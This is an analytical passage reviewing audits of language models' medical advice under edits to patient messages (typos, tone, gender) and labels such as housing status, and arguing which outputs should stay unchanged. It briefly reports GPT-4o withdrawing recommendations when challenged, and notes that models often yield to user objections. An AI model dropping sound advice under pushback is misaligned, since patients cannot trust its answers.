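The messages came from OncQA, which pairs invented summaries of cancer patients' records with a question from the patient, and r/AskaDocs, a collection of health questions that people posted on Reddit. After dropping cases where gender could matter, Gourabathina and colleagues had 61 cases from OncQA and 147 from r/AskaDocs. They tested GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a model specialised for medicine. Newer models have since superseded all four.

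Each model wrote a free-text reply, from which Llama-3-8B extracted yes or no answers to whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether the patient should come in to see a clinician, and whether the patient needs a test, a referral or some other medical resource. The models ran three times on each case, at a setting that lets answers vary, so the researchers could subtract the instability floor, the share of cases in which a model's answer differs between two runs of the same version. The table gives the results for the question about managing at home, in percentage points above that floor. The researchers used clinicians' answers, available for most cases, to determine which switches were wrong.

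| Edit | Advice changed | Switched to home care | Switched wrongly to home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
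| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Advice on the other two questions changed less often, at rates 2.8 points above the floor for clinic visits and 3.2 points above it for tests and other resources.

The university's summary, MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but the paper's figure of about 7% counts changes of advice in either direction. The paper's summary row shows a 4.55-point rise in switches towards home care, while the plain average of the nine separate figures is 3.8 points.

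Overall accuracy on these questions did not change, so gains and losses must have cancelled out. Gourabathina told MIT News that failing to recommend a needed visit is much more harmful than recommending an unneeded one. This is a good reason to report the two kinds of error separately, but it doesn't show that informal writing reliably leads to less care. Gourabathina and colleagues say they are not claiming that any particular edit has an effect in a consistent direction. They also repeated the test with the randomness turned off, but the results are hard to use. They assume a baseline flip rate of zero and report that 24% of recommendations flipped, but their table also shows 24% for the unedited messages.

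A second experiment gives cleaner evidence. The models diagnosed 1,333 cases from medical exams and dermatology, with seven of the nine edits. The researchers left out the two tone edits because clinicians, not patients, had written the cases. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points when the model read the case as a vignette and by 7.6 when it questioned a simulated patient over several turns. Typing errors alone lowered accuracy by 7.0 points in the vignettes. Typing errors don't change which disease a patient has, so this drop is a failure whether or not models should respond to tone.

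### The difference for women

When messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. Under most of the edits, they also changed their advice about clinic visits more often for women, and more often wrongly stopped recommending a visit. Advice about home care changed more for men, but the models wrongly told a larger share of women to manage at home.

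This pattern is worrying, but it does not come from a counterfactual comparison of women with men, because the women and men in the data had different complaints. If more of the women's cases lay near the threshold between staying at home and seeing a doctor, the same disturbance would change more of the model's answers for women even if the model ignored sex. Swapping the gender within each case tests the effect of gender more directly. *Sense and Sensitivity*, from the same group, separated its swapped cases by the patient's original gender and found that most gaps in accuracy were not significant. The exception was MedGemma-27B, which was less accurate about clinic visits for the originally female patients both before and after the swap. If the word "female" had caused the errors, the gap should have reversed after the swap.

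Gourabathina and colleagues also removed the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The best model was right 55% of the time, yet advice still differed between patients a model guessed were women and those it guessed were men. The guesses may have depended on the illness. GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the cancer patients it guessed were female. A model that tends to guess "male" for serious cases will show this kind of gap even if gender doesn't affect its advice.

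### Whether the edits are really non-clinical

Gourabathina and colleagues call their edits non-clinical because the team excluded conditions linked to one sex, left the lists of diagnoses and medicines untouched, and checked the model-written edits by hand. Message length also changed little, with the Reddit posts averaging 175 words before editing, 182 with uncertain language and 193 with colorful language. The team chose edits that imitate patients who might be at a disadvantage, so typing errors and extra spaces represent people with little technical skill or limited English.

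The argument works well for spaces, capitals and random typing errors. Garbled writing can occasionally be a sign of confusion or a stroke, but randomly inserted letters are a poor imitation of that. The argument is weaker for tone. The uncertain edit is meant to represent patients with health anxiety, which can need treatment. Hedging also makes the patient's report slightly less certain, as when one cancer patient's "I've developed a rash" became "I think I've developed a rash".

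The edits go much further in a companion dataset, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025). In one example, a woman on chemotherapy writes that she feels really lightheaded and almost passed out when she got up. In the uncertain version, she feels "sort of lightheaded", thinks she might have almost passed out, suspects it could be nothing, and asks about drinking some water. In the colorful version, she is "totally freaked out" and asks whether she should go to the emergency room. These versions differ in severity and in what she asks, so a doctor who gave them different advice might simply be reading them carefully. The uncertain edit also lengthened the Reddit posts from an average of 164 words to 264.

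### How people and models differed in MedPerturb

MedPerturb contains 800 clinical contexts. Half of its 200 original cases are patients' messages, each in five versions (the original, two gender edits and two tone edits). The other half are clinical vignettes, each in three versions (the original, a conversation between an AI doctor and an AI patient, and a summary of that conversation). GPT-4, two Llama models and a larger Palmyra-Med answered the same three questions as before. So did 36 medical students, nearly a third of them in their first two years, with three readings per context. The paper nevertheless calls these "human expert reads".

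Gourabathina and colleagues report that gender and tone affected the models more, while format affected the students more. When a summary replaced the original vignette, the students recommended home management over 30% more often and tests or other resources 20% less often, whereas the models' recommendations hardly changed. This may be because the summaries left out or played down something important.

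The finding about tone rests on an unusual measure. The models almost never recommended home management and almost always recommended a test or other resource, so average rates had little room to move. The researchers therefore used mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to the other:

MI = Σ P(a, b) · log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) · P(b))]

Here a is the answer to the original, b is the answer to the edited version, and the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. The paper interprets a higher value as greater stability. But a model that answers no to home management in every case, edited or not, scores zero even though its answers never change (a flip rate of zero). A student who answers yes half the time and changes 10% of their answers, equally in both directions, scores 0.53 bits and so looks more stable than the model. For the format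 edits, the paper switches to the flip rate, which favours a model that always gives the same answer. Some of the contrast between people and models may therefore come from the change of measure.

*Sense and Sensitivity* avoids this problem by comparing accuracy, and it used ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. The models were still more sensitive than the physicians. Colorful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. In cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same, the four edits lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen, but only 1.3 for MedGemma-27B, which had the lowest accuracy to begin with.

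However, the direction of the effect differed from the earlier study's. These models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the edits tended to widen that gap. The direction also varied by case. Making the patient sound less certain led all five models to start recommending a test or referral for stomach pain after a spicy lunch. The same kind of edit led four of the five to drop both the clinic visit and the test for a patient with a week of trouble swallowing, though the physicians wanted both.

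### Clinicians' reactions as the standard

Asking whether doctors would change their advice can help, but it may not settle the matter. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author of all three studies, told MIT News that language models "are fragile to changes that human clinicians are not". Doctors have met many frightened patients, so if an edit does not change their advice, it probably did not add an obvious danger sign.

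In *Sense and Sensitivity*, however, the doctors' majority recommendation changed for about 9% to 27% of the tone edits, depending on the edit and the question. It changed nearly as often for the gender edits (10% to 23%), which suggests that much of the change reflects ordinary disagreement among doctors. No doctor saw two versions of the same case, so the comparison is partly between different doctors. A second panel reading the unedited messages would have provided an instability floor for doctors, like the one the earlier study subtracted for models.

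Agreement also depends on who the readers are. The MedPerturb students scored only 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the physicians scored 0.81 to 0.87 on a similar scale. They agreed least about patients' own messages and about who could manage at home, where most of the interesting flips occur.

Clinicians on a panel may agree unanimously and still share a bad habit. In *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management*, 87 primary care physicians gave reassurance as their reason for ordering laboratory tests in 20% of the patients they tested. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* attributes many low-value scans to the anxiety of the clinicians who order them. A model that learned to order a scan for every frightened patient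 could match such clinicians' decisions perfectly.

A doctor's unease does, however, carry some diagnostic information. *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value of General Practitioners' Gut Feelings* followed 1,385 patients for two months. Serious disease emerged in 12.2% of the patients who had alarmed their doctor, compared with 4.6% of all patients, though doctors had felt no alarm about roughly 41% of those who turned out to be seriously ill. These doctors saw their patients in person, whereas a model given a tone-edited message has only the words to go on.

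Clinicians are therefore more useful for checking the edits than for setting the standard. If their majority answer changes, the auditor should reread the edit before attributing the problem to the model. If it doesn't, the edit may still have changed something that a yes-or-no answer can't capture, as *Sense and Sensitivity* acknowledges.

### Whether tests reassure

If a test relieved an anxious patient's worry, a model might be right to recommend it to her and not to a calm patient with the same symptoms. Rolfe and Burton's 2013 meta-analysis covered 14 randomised trials (3,828 patients) of tests for symptoms unlikely to come from serious disease. Three trials measured worry about illness and found no overall effect (an odds ratio of 0.87, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.39). Two found no effect on general anxiety, and ten found none on whether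 symptoms persisted.

Tests seemed to reduce later visits slightly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In many patients, diagnostic testing isn’t reassuring after all* (2013), doctors would have to test 16 to 26 patients to avoid one visit. TheNNT's *Diagnostic Testing in Low Pretest Probability Patients for Patient Reassurance* adds that the patients' risk of serious disease was roughly 0.5% to 3% and that none of the trials took place in emergency departments or on wards.

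The confidence interval for worry includes both a substantial reduction and an increase. The trials show that doctors have little basis for expecting a test to reassure patients, but not that tests never do. Later evidence is mixed. *Patient-centred outcomes of imaging tests* found that patients report anxiety while they wait for a scan and relief when it rules something out. In *Patient-reported outcomes associated with cancer screening*, a review of people who mostly had no symptoms, one study found less anxiety after normal bowel screening results, while another found a moderate rise in about 20% of men with a normal prostate test.

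The most anxious patients may benefit least from testing. *Reassuring patients about normal test results* (Penzien and Rains, 2007) observes that every practising doctor has seen normal results fail to reassure. In one study of people with stomach symptoms, those with high health anxiety felt reassured after a normal gastroscopy (a camera examination of the stomach), but their worry began to return within 24 hours. *Patient-Centered Medicine* warns that a series of tests strengthens the belief that there must be something to find, and may reveal harmless abnormalities that lead to more tests.

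Explanation is the main alternative to testing. The Incidental Economist describes research by Adrian Traeger and colleagues on low back pain, in which structured education from trained practitioners reassured patients more than usual care did. Education prevented one later visit for every 17 patients, and tests prevented one for about every 20. Explanation does not always help, and *An intervention to reassure patients about test results* reports a pilot trial at a chest pain clinic in which an extra talk with a nurse made no significant difference, though the talk mostly repeated a pamphlet the patients already had.

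The evidence supports requiring the same tests for anxious and calm patients when serious disease is very unlikely, but not when the decision between testing and waiting is close. *Identifying opportunities for shared decision-making through patients' and physicians' perceptions* considers a man of 68 with repeated vertigo and a normal examination. A brain scan finds something serious in one or two of every 100 people with dizziness. The doctor should explain the choice between waiting and further investigation, including the risk of false alarms, and ask the man which he prefers. If he could not bear the uncertainty, he might reasonably choose the scan.

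The same issue arises in low-risk prostate cancer when monitoring and surgery are both reasonable. In the threshold model, years of dreading the next check-up count as a harm of leaving the cancer untreated. But the AI model can't judge from a patient's anxious tone how great that harm would be for him. He may be more afraid of the operation, so the AI model should ask him.

### What fear may change

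The first draft of requirements for the woman with the infected leg had one column for anxious tone. It needs three because an anxious message can combine an unusual writing style, a symptom, and a reason to choose a different plan.

| Output | Writing style | Anxiety as a symptom | Anxiety as a reason for a different plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Same | Same physical diagnoses, perhaps with an anxiety disorder added | Same |
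| Urgency | Same | Higher if the distress is itself dangerous or fits a dangerous illness | Same |
| Tests | Same | Any that the anxiety itself calls for | Same, unless the decision is close and she states a preference |
| Treatment | Same | Same for the leg, perhaps with help for the anxiety | Same, unless two options are close |
| Disposition | Same | Same unless the distress needs urgent care | Usually the same |
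| Follow-up | Same | Covers the anxiety too | Sooner, or at a fixed time |
| Wording | Same facts, with a question if something is unclear | Asks how long the worry has lasted | Explains what is unlikely and when to return |

Anxiety is common enough among some patients that it should be recorded separately. In *The burden of persistent symptom diagnoses in primary care patients*, 15% of patients with persistent symptoms had moderate to severe anxiety, compared with 1% of the control group. *Illness Anxiety Disorder* (Espiridion, Fuchs and Oladunjoye, 2021) describes a condition in which people with few or no physical symptoms remain afraid of serious illness despite a doctor's reassurance. Fear can also be part of a physical illness. In one of the Reddit posts in *The Medium is the Message*, a 21-year-old woman describes how she collapsed, convulsed and woke with "immediate, intense anxiety",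 crying for no reason she could name. A nurse practitioner told her she had only fainted. An edit that made her message calmer might remove part of the description of a seizure.

Wording is the part of a reply that most clearly should change when a patient is anxious, and models can change it without altering the medical content. In *DischargeSim* (2025), which simulates conversations with patients who are leaving hospital, anxious patients received more supportive replies while factual accuracy stayed fairly stable, though smaller models tended to overreact. Models can also underreact. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) describes one that listed alarming diagnoses without acknowledging their effect on the user, and others that said they were sorry about the first complaint but not when giving worse news later. Kind wording alone does not make a reply safe. *Governing the attention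 dividend* defines reassurance as telling patients what a doctor has ruled out, which symptoms should bring them back, and who is responsible for following up.

The evidence supports requiring every medical output to stay the same when messages differ only in spacing, capitalization or typing errors. The same requirement should apply to everyday vocabulary, although Zhao and Yang (2026) warn in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* that models may misinterpret clinical details in informal language. If an output changes with the vocabulary, an auditor can ask the model to restate the symptoms, which helps to distinguish a misreading from prejudice about the writer.

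After adding only fear to a patient's message, an auditor can reasonably require the model to give the same physical diagnosis, urgency and treatment. The auditor can add a sentence such as "I'm terrified" and leave the rest of the message unchanged. In a case far from any decision threshold, the model should also recommend the same tests.

The evidence does not support requiring the same answer when the edit makes the symptoms themselves less certain. If a woman on chemotherapy says she might have almost passed out but isn't sure, the best reply may be to ask what happened. MedPerturb and *Sense and Sensitivity* required a yes or no, so models could not ask.

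## Housing status in emergency recommendations

Housing affects what a patient can do after leaving hospital, so if adding the word "unhoused" changes a model's answer, the change is harder to interpret than one caused by a typing error. The largest audit to vary housing appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half of the cases were real and half synthetic.

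Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, had already described a smaller round with 500 synthetic cases, 23 labels and 432,000 answers. The models chose from fixed options on four questions:

- Triage priority: non-urgent or urgent
- Further testing: none, blood tests and a heart tracing, basic imaging such as an X-ray, or advanced imaging such as ultrasound, CT or MRI
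- Treatment: as an outpatient, under observation, on a ward, or in intensive care
- Mental health assessment: indicated or not indicated

The published study covered the same four decisions. It compared each answer with a physician-derived baseline and with the same model's answer to the unlabelled case. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models more often directed patients labelled as unhoused, Black or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive interventions or mental health evaluations. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. The models recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients labelled as high-income, and often recommended only basic tests or none for those labelled as low- or middle-income. These differences remained statistically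 significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The researchers concluded that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported differences this large, and that the models might therefore be biased. A smaller difference could still be justified, depending on the output.

### What the doctors judged

In the 2024 round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the vignettes, and a primary care physician and an emergency physician reviewed 200 of them for realism. Fewer than 5% needed changes. Two physicians later looked at cases where at least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment only after a label was added, and they found no clinical reason for the assessment. One of these patients was a 70-year-old with a history of high blood pressure who had severe chest pain spreading to the back.

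A review of this kind can establish that nothing in the symptoms calls for a psychiatrist. It is less useful for judging disposition, unless the doctors also consider what they would do for a patient who has nowhere to go. If they set a baseline by reading only the unlabelled case, the auditor treats the right answer for a housed patient as right for everyone, and so assumes that housing status should not change the recommendation, which is what the audit was supposed to examine.

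The scoring in the 2024 round has a similar problem. Omar and colleagues defined a model's bias score as the average absolute difference between each group's mean answer and the mean for unlabelled patients, so a difference in either direction counts as bias. A model that rightly kept an unhoused patient overnight would score worse than one that discharged him to the street.

The scores are still useful for comparing outputs. They ranged from 0.7% to 2.3% for urgency, 0.3% to 1.2% for testing and 1.0% to 2.4% for treatment, but from 2.2% to 25.0% for mental health assessment. Omar and colleagues did not control for variation between repeated runs, so they had no instability floor. Random flips mostly cancel out in an average over 500 cases, but some of the smallest scores may still be noise, though the mental health scores are too large for noise to explain.

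### What the guidance covers

The National Health Care for the Homeless Council's *Adapted Clinical Guidelines* exist because standard guidelines often overlook how homelessness limits a patient's access to services or ability to follow a plan. They cover particular diseases, and the council presented a revision on diabetes medicines in 2019. According to *The Homeless in America*, an article for family doctors, the 2004 guidelines rested almost entirely on expert consensus because there was almost no well-researched evidence that distinguished the care of homeless patients from that of other people.

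A Canadian network of clinicians, academics, officials and people who had been homeless published a broader guideline in 2020. According to McGill University, its first recommendation is to connect the patient with a local housing coordinator or case manager, and the network planned to update the guideline every five years. The other recommendations cover income support, case management, treatment for opioid addiction and services that make drug use less dangerous. The guideline does not recommend that emergency doctors rank homeless patients as more urgent or order scans for them.

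Most of this advice is about making a plan work, but none of the four audit questions offered answers of that kind. A model could not recommend a housing coordinator, a simpler drug schedule or a bed outside the hospital, however accurately it assessed the patient's situation.

### Urgency, imaging and procedures

Housing had little effect on urgency in the 2024 round. Across all nine models, the label "unhoused" and four other labels each raised the urgency score by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than two extra urgent patients per 100. One small model, Gemma-2-9B, showed a larger increase for unhoused patients, 0.056.

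An auditor could defend a small increase for unhoused patients if the vignettes left out how badly hurt the patient was. *Patterns of alcohol and drug screening in trauma patients* analyses about a million adults in a US trauma database from 2021, of whom 9,466 were unhoused. Severe injuries (20.9% against 16.9%) and moderately reduced consciousness (8.5% against 5.6%) were more common among the unhoused. But if a vignette states the injuries, vital signs and level of consciousness, the model doesn't need housing status to estimate severity. The auditor can then require the same urgency for housed and unhoused patients, except for conditions that living outdoors makes worse within hours, such as hypothermia.

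The case for changing imaging is narrower. Suppose a patient has mild stomach pain that is probably harmless but could be early appendicitis. A doctor might send a housed patient home with instructions to return if the pain moves or worsens. That plan depends on the patient noticing the change and getting back to the hospital at night. If a homeless patient has no phone or transport, a scan before she leaves may be safer. The expected change is therefore earlier testing, and only where the doctor would otherwise have watched and waited. A model that offered her less testing because she was unlikely to come back for the results would make her situation worse.

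Omar and colleagues report that income labels changed the amount of testing when they combined the models, but they do not report this effect for housing labels. The income effect is a separate problem, because a scan has the same diagnostic value whatever the patient earns.

The finding about invasive care rests on an "invasiveness score", which Omar and colleagues calculated by averaging the answers on urgency, testing and treatment. None of the four questions in the 2024 round asked about an operation or any other procedure. A patient who moved from outpatient care to observation counted as receiving more invasive care even if she had no procedure.

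A later audit, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), did include a question about a procedure. Levartovsky and colleagues used ChatGPT-o1 to write 100 clinic cases, which two senior gastroenterologists reviewed. Ten models read each case once without a label and once with each of 33 labels. Each time, they answered four questions: whether the bowel disease was functional (meaning that the gut works badly without visible damage), whether the patient needed more tests, whether endoscopy was necessary, and whether to refer the patient to mental health services. This produced 136,000 responses. Levartovsky and colleagues emphasise the differences in mental health referrals.

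Housing does not affect whether someone with rectal bleeding needs a camera examination of the bowel, so an auditor can require the same answer on necessity. But the hospital should consider housing when arranging the examination. The patient has to take strong laxatives beforehand, which is close to impossible without a private toilet, and usually needs somebody to take her home after sedation. A good plan for a patient without housing might have her prepare in hospital. The yes-or-no question about endoscopy separates the need from these arrangements, so it tests invariance better than the invasiveness score does.

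### Where the patient goes next

Disposition is the output that housing most clearly ought to change. The calculation below uses invented numbers. Suppose that a failed course of home treatment costs 10, counting harm to the patient and the expense of treating a worse illness together, and that admission costs 1 and always works. If home treatment fails with probability p, its expected cost is 10p. Admission is better when

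10p > 1, that is, when p > 0.1

This is the treatment threshold H ÷ (H + B) again, with H = 1 and B = 10 − 1 = 9.

Two hypothetical patients have the same infection. Home treatment fails with probability 0.05 for the housed patient, who has a clean bed and a fridge for his medicine, and 0.20 for the unhoused one. A third option, a supervised bed outside the hospital with nurse visits, costs 0.3 and cuts the unhoused patient's probability of failure to 0.06.

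| Disposition | Housed patient | Unhoused patient |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | 10 × 0.20 = 2.0 |
| Supervised bed | Worth it only if failure falls below 0.02 | 0.3 + 10 × 0.06 = 0.9 |
| Admission | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Discharge is the best plan for the housed patient. For the unhoused patient, the supervised bed is slightly better than admission, and discharge is the worst option. If a model had to recommend the same plan for both, discharge would leave the unhoused patient 1.1 worse off than the best plan would, and admission would leave the housed patient 0.5 worse off.

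The result depends on the figures. If the supervised bed cut the chance of failure only to 0.08, its cost would be 1.1 and admission would be the best option. A cheaper remedy, such as giving the man in the UCLA case the tablets he could not afford, might also make the bed unnecessary. If this cut the chance of failure from 0.20 to 0.08 at almost no cost, discharge with the tablets would cost about 0.8 and be the best option.

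The most important number is the assumed failure rate of 0.20 for unhoused patients. If the true rate is 0.08, a model that assumes 0.20 will admit people who would have done well outside the hospital. The rate also varies greatly among unhoused patients, since one may sleep in a doorway and another in a shelter with a nurse on duty. An auditor who wants to defend an expected change in disposition should therefore state in the vignette where the patient sleeps and what care is available there.

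Hospitals often have nowhere to send homeless patients to recover after discharge, or fail to arrange it. *Taking care of people experiencing homelessness*, a case study of a volunteer medical service in Brescia, Italy, says hospital discharge needs better coordination when homeless patients require housing while they recover. In the United States, medical respite programmes offer beds to homeless people who are too ill for the street but not ill enough for a hospital ward. An auditor has to decide whether such a bed is available in the vignette, because recommending one is useless in a town that has none.

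In the 2024 round, the models recommended higher levels of care for unhoused patients. The treatment score rose by 13.6% in Phi-3.5-mini and by 7.7% in Qwen-2-7B, both small models, and the increase was statistically significant across all nine models. By the calculation above, good reasoning about aftercare would also raise the score. Because the options didn't include supervised beds, admission or observation was the closest available answer.

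But there is evidence against this charitable reading. The models also recommended more inpatient care for patients labelled as Black, Arab, Middle Eastern or transgender, and none of those labels indicates that the patient has no bed to go to. The models may have treated all of these labels as signs of a more serious case. Omar and colleagues similarly suggest that the models associate unhoused and transgender patients too strongly with severe illness.

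An auditor can separate the two explanations by adding to the unhoused version that the patient has a supervised bed with daily nursing starting that night. If the model recommends more admissions because unhoused patients lack aftercare, most of the increase should disappear. If it is responding to the label itself, the increase should remain. The auditor could also include a housed patient who lives alone, cannot climb his stairs and has no one to help him. If lack of aftercare explains the increase, the model should recommend admitting him more often too, though no demographic label applies to him.

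### The base-rate argument for mental health assessments

Recommendations for mental health assessment showed the largest differences in both 2024 and 2025. Omar and colleagues report that the models recommended assessment about 41% more often for unhoused patients and about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients. In the gastroenterology audit, the odds ratio for referral was 1.63 for Black unhoused patients (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 1.99). If a model refers 20 of every 100 unlabelled patients, this odds ratio corresponds to about 29 of every 100 Black unhoused patients. Unhoused patients of every race had higher odds of referral, as did patients labelled as low-income (1.49) or unemployed (1.48).

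A defender of the models can reply that mental illness is more common among homeless people and often goes undiagnosed, and that an emergency visit may be a person's only contact with a doctor for months. Clinicians already adjust screening to prevalence. A newsletter from the HCH Clinicians' Network, a US group of clinicians who treat homeless people, reported that 17% to 45% of homeless adults had hepatitis C, against 1.6% of the general population, and argued that some standard preventive care advice therefore needed adjusting. Those figures are out of date, but the reasoning is sound, because a doctor who ignored a real difference in risk would miss treatable disease.

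GPT-4o defended its recommendations in much the same way. Omar and colleagues questioned it about 40 cases in which it had recommended an assessment only after a label was added. In 30 of them it explicitly cited the patient's group, often explaining that such patients were more vulnerable and that doctors tended to overlook their problems. When challenged, it withdrew the recommendation in 20 of those 30 cases. Omar and colleagues take the reversals as a sign that the label had influenced the advice too much. But language models often change their answers when a user objects, so the reversals are weak evidence that the original advice was wrong.

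The argument against the models starts from the patient's complaint. A man who hurt his back lifting a box wants help with his back, and his housing is not evidence that the pain is psychological. Omar and colleagues warn that unnecessary referrals can stigmatise patients, reduce their trust and divert attention from other medical needs. Diverting attention would be dangerous for the patient with severe chest pain. The researchers accept that higher rates of depression may explain part of the pattern, but not its size.

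Both sides can be right, because an offer of screening and a referral have different thresholds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 25% of unhoused patients and 8% of housed ones have unrecognised depression. Asking two questions about mood takes little time, so the benefit of asking someone who is depressed might be nine times the harm of asking someone who is not, which would put the threshold for asking at 10%. A referral takes up an appointment and may attach a lasting label to the patient's record. If its benefit to a depressed patient only equals its harm to one who is not depressed, the threshold is 50%. The doctor should offer the questions to the unhoused patient and refer neither patient on the basis of housing alone.

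The patient's answers then matter more than the base rate. If the questions correctly flag 80% of depressed people and wrongly flag 20% of the others, an unhoused patient who screens positive has a 57% probability of depression (0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.15)), which is above the threshold for referral. A housed patient with the same answers has a probability of about 26%, so the doctor might ask more questions before referring them. Housing still affects the decision, but only in combination with what the patient reports.

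The options "indicated" and "not indicated" cannot express this difference, because a model would have answered "indicated" whether it was recommending two quick questions or a psychiatrist.

Even so, prevalence is a poor explanation for what the models did. In the 2024 round, Omar and colleagues list five example cases in which most models added a mental health assessment after seeing certain labels. "Heterosexual" had this effect in four of the five, including the back injury, though heterosexual people are not thought to have unusually high rates of mental illness. The models may have treated sexual orientation as relevant simply because the case mentioned it.

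Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* that earlier audits often put the identity label at the start of the case, where a doctor would normally write it only if it mattered to the patient's care. In their clinical notes, they put it where doctors would usually record it. They also decide in advance whether identity should affect the answer. It should not for a gay man with two days of cough and a runny nose, but it can for a bisexual man asking about prevention after sex without a condom. An auditor testing the effect of housing status could similarly move "no fixed address" from the first line to the social history and check whether the recommendation still changes.

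The direction of the effect also varies between audits. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 synthetic emergency cases of dizziness, running every combination of case, label and model ten times. This time the models referred homeless patients to mental health services less often than patients with no label, by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 9.5). For Black homeless patients the gap was 9.1 points. The repeated runs make it unlikely that the reversal is noise. The three audits share several researchers and a common design, so the different result probably comes from the cases, the models or the wording of the questions.

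Homeless people's rates of mental illness did not fall between these audits. Dizziness can itself be a symptom of anxiety, and the models may have attributed it to anxiety when the patient had no housing label, but to alcohol or physical illness when the patient was labelled homeless. If so, the label replaced one assumption with another. The differences were largest in ambiguous cases and shrank when the vignettes contained clearer diagnostic information, as one would expect if the models were using the label to make up for missing information.

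*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, a more capable model than GPT-4o, on 500 emergency cases with the same four questions and found no improvement. GPT-5 flagged patients with several LGBTQIA+ labels for mental health screening in 100% of cases, against 41% to 73% for comparable groups with GPT-4o. The exact comparison is uncertain because the 2024 round gives very similar figures for GPT-4o (40.6% for transgender men and 73.3% for unhoused patients) as increases over unlabelled patients, not as shares of cases. But if a model flags every patient in a group, the other details of the case are not affecting its recommendation, and no plausible base rate would justify referring every patient.

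Offering brief screening to everyone in a group could be defensible if the benefit outweighs the burden and patients can decline. An auditor should therefore ask about screening and referral separately. If reliable local figures show a large difference in unrecognised illness between housed and unhoused patients, the auditor can expect more offers of screening to unhoused patients. Referral should stay the same unless the vignette includes a symptom, a relevant history or a request for help. The Canadian guideline similarly ties access to psychiatric services to a history of severe mental illness. Adding such a history to both versions of the back injury case would make a good positive control, because the model should then consider mental health care for the housed patient as well.

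## Language ability and the need for an interpreter

A patient's language affects how much a clinician can learn from her and how much of the advice she understands. An auditor therefore has to decide which of these effects to test. There are three common ways to vary language.

### A label, an accent on the page, or another language

The simplest edit adds a note such as "needs an interpreter" to a case written in standard English. The note leaves the clinical facts unchanged, so if the diagnosis changes more often than it would between repeated runs, the model is responding to the note. This is the best test for prejudice against a label, but it doesn't measure how well the model understands people. Bellibatlu and colleagues, who use a one-line label like this, point out that real records also reveal a patient's background through names, postcodes and the style of the notes, and that a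 model may respond to those cues while ignoring an explicit label. The label's form also needs care. In their earlier design, the limited-English version differed from the others in form as well as content, so they now give every version the same fields with the same number of words.

An auditor can instead rewrite the patient's own message in non-native English. Random typing errors, as in the tone studies, don't resemble second-language grammar. A patient who writes "I have pain since three days in down of belly" has had lower abdominal pain for three days, and a model should give her the same advice as a fluent writer. This tests comprehension, but the rewriting can lose facts. For example, "I am hot" might mean a fever or a warm room. The auditor should first ask clinicians to list the facts they can extract from each version, and discard the pair if the lists differ.

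Holding the whole conversation in another language mainly tests how well the model handles medicine in that language. *MIRA* (2026) put 60 low-risk medical questions to five general-purpose models in English and Chinese. Worse answers in Chinese leave a patient worse off whatever the cause, but the cause may be a shortage of Chinese medical text in training rather than anything the model infers about Chinese speakers. Some answers should also differ, because a person writing in Chinese may live in a country with other drug names and another emergency number. *MIRA* compared its invented questions with real posts on Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, but that check used only ten data points, one per model per language. The results don't extend to riskier medical decisions.

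A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a model may give the same advice with or without the phrase "needs an interpreter" but still misread the patient's own sentences.

### The risk in hospital and what reduces it

About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English proficiency in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). The best-known study of their safety in hospital, a pilot by Divi, Koss and colleagues titled *Language proficiency and adverse events in US hospitals* (2007), reviewed 1,083 incident reports from six hospitals in 2005. Of these, 251 concerned patients with limited English.

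| Share of reported incidents | Limited English | English-speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Caused physical harm | 49.1% | 29.5% |
| Caused moderate harm or worse | 23.0% | 7.2% |
| Involved a communication failure | 52.4% | 35.9% |
| Involved a poor assessment of the patient's needs | 14.7% | 6.4% |

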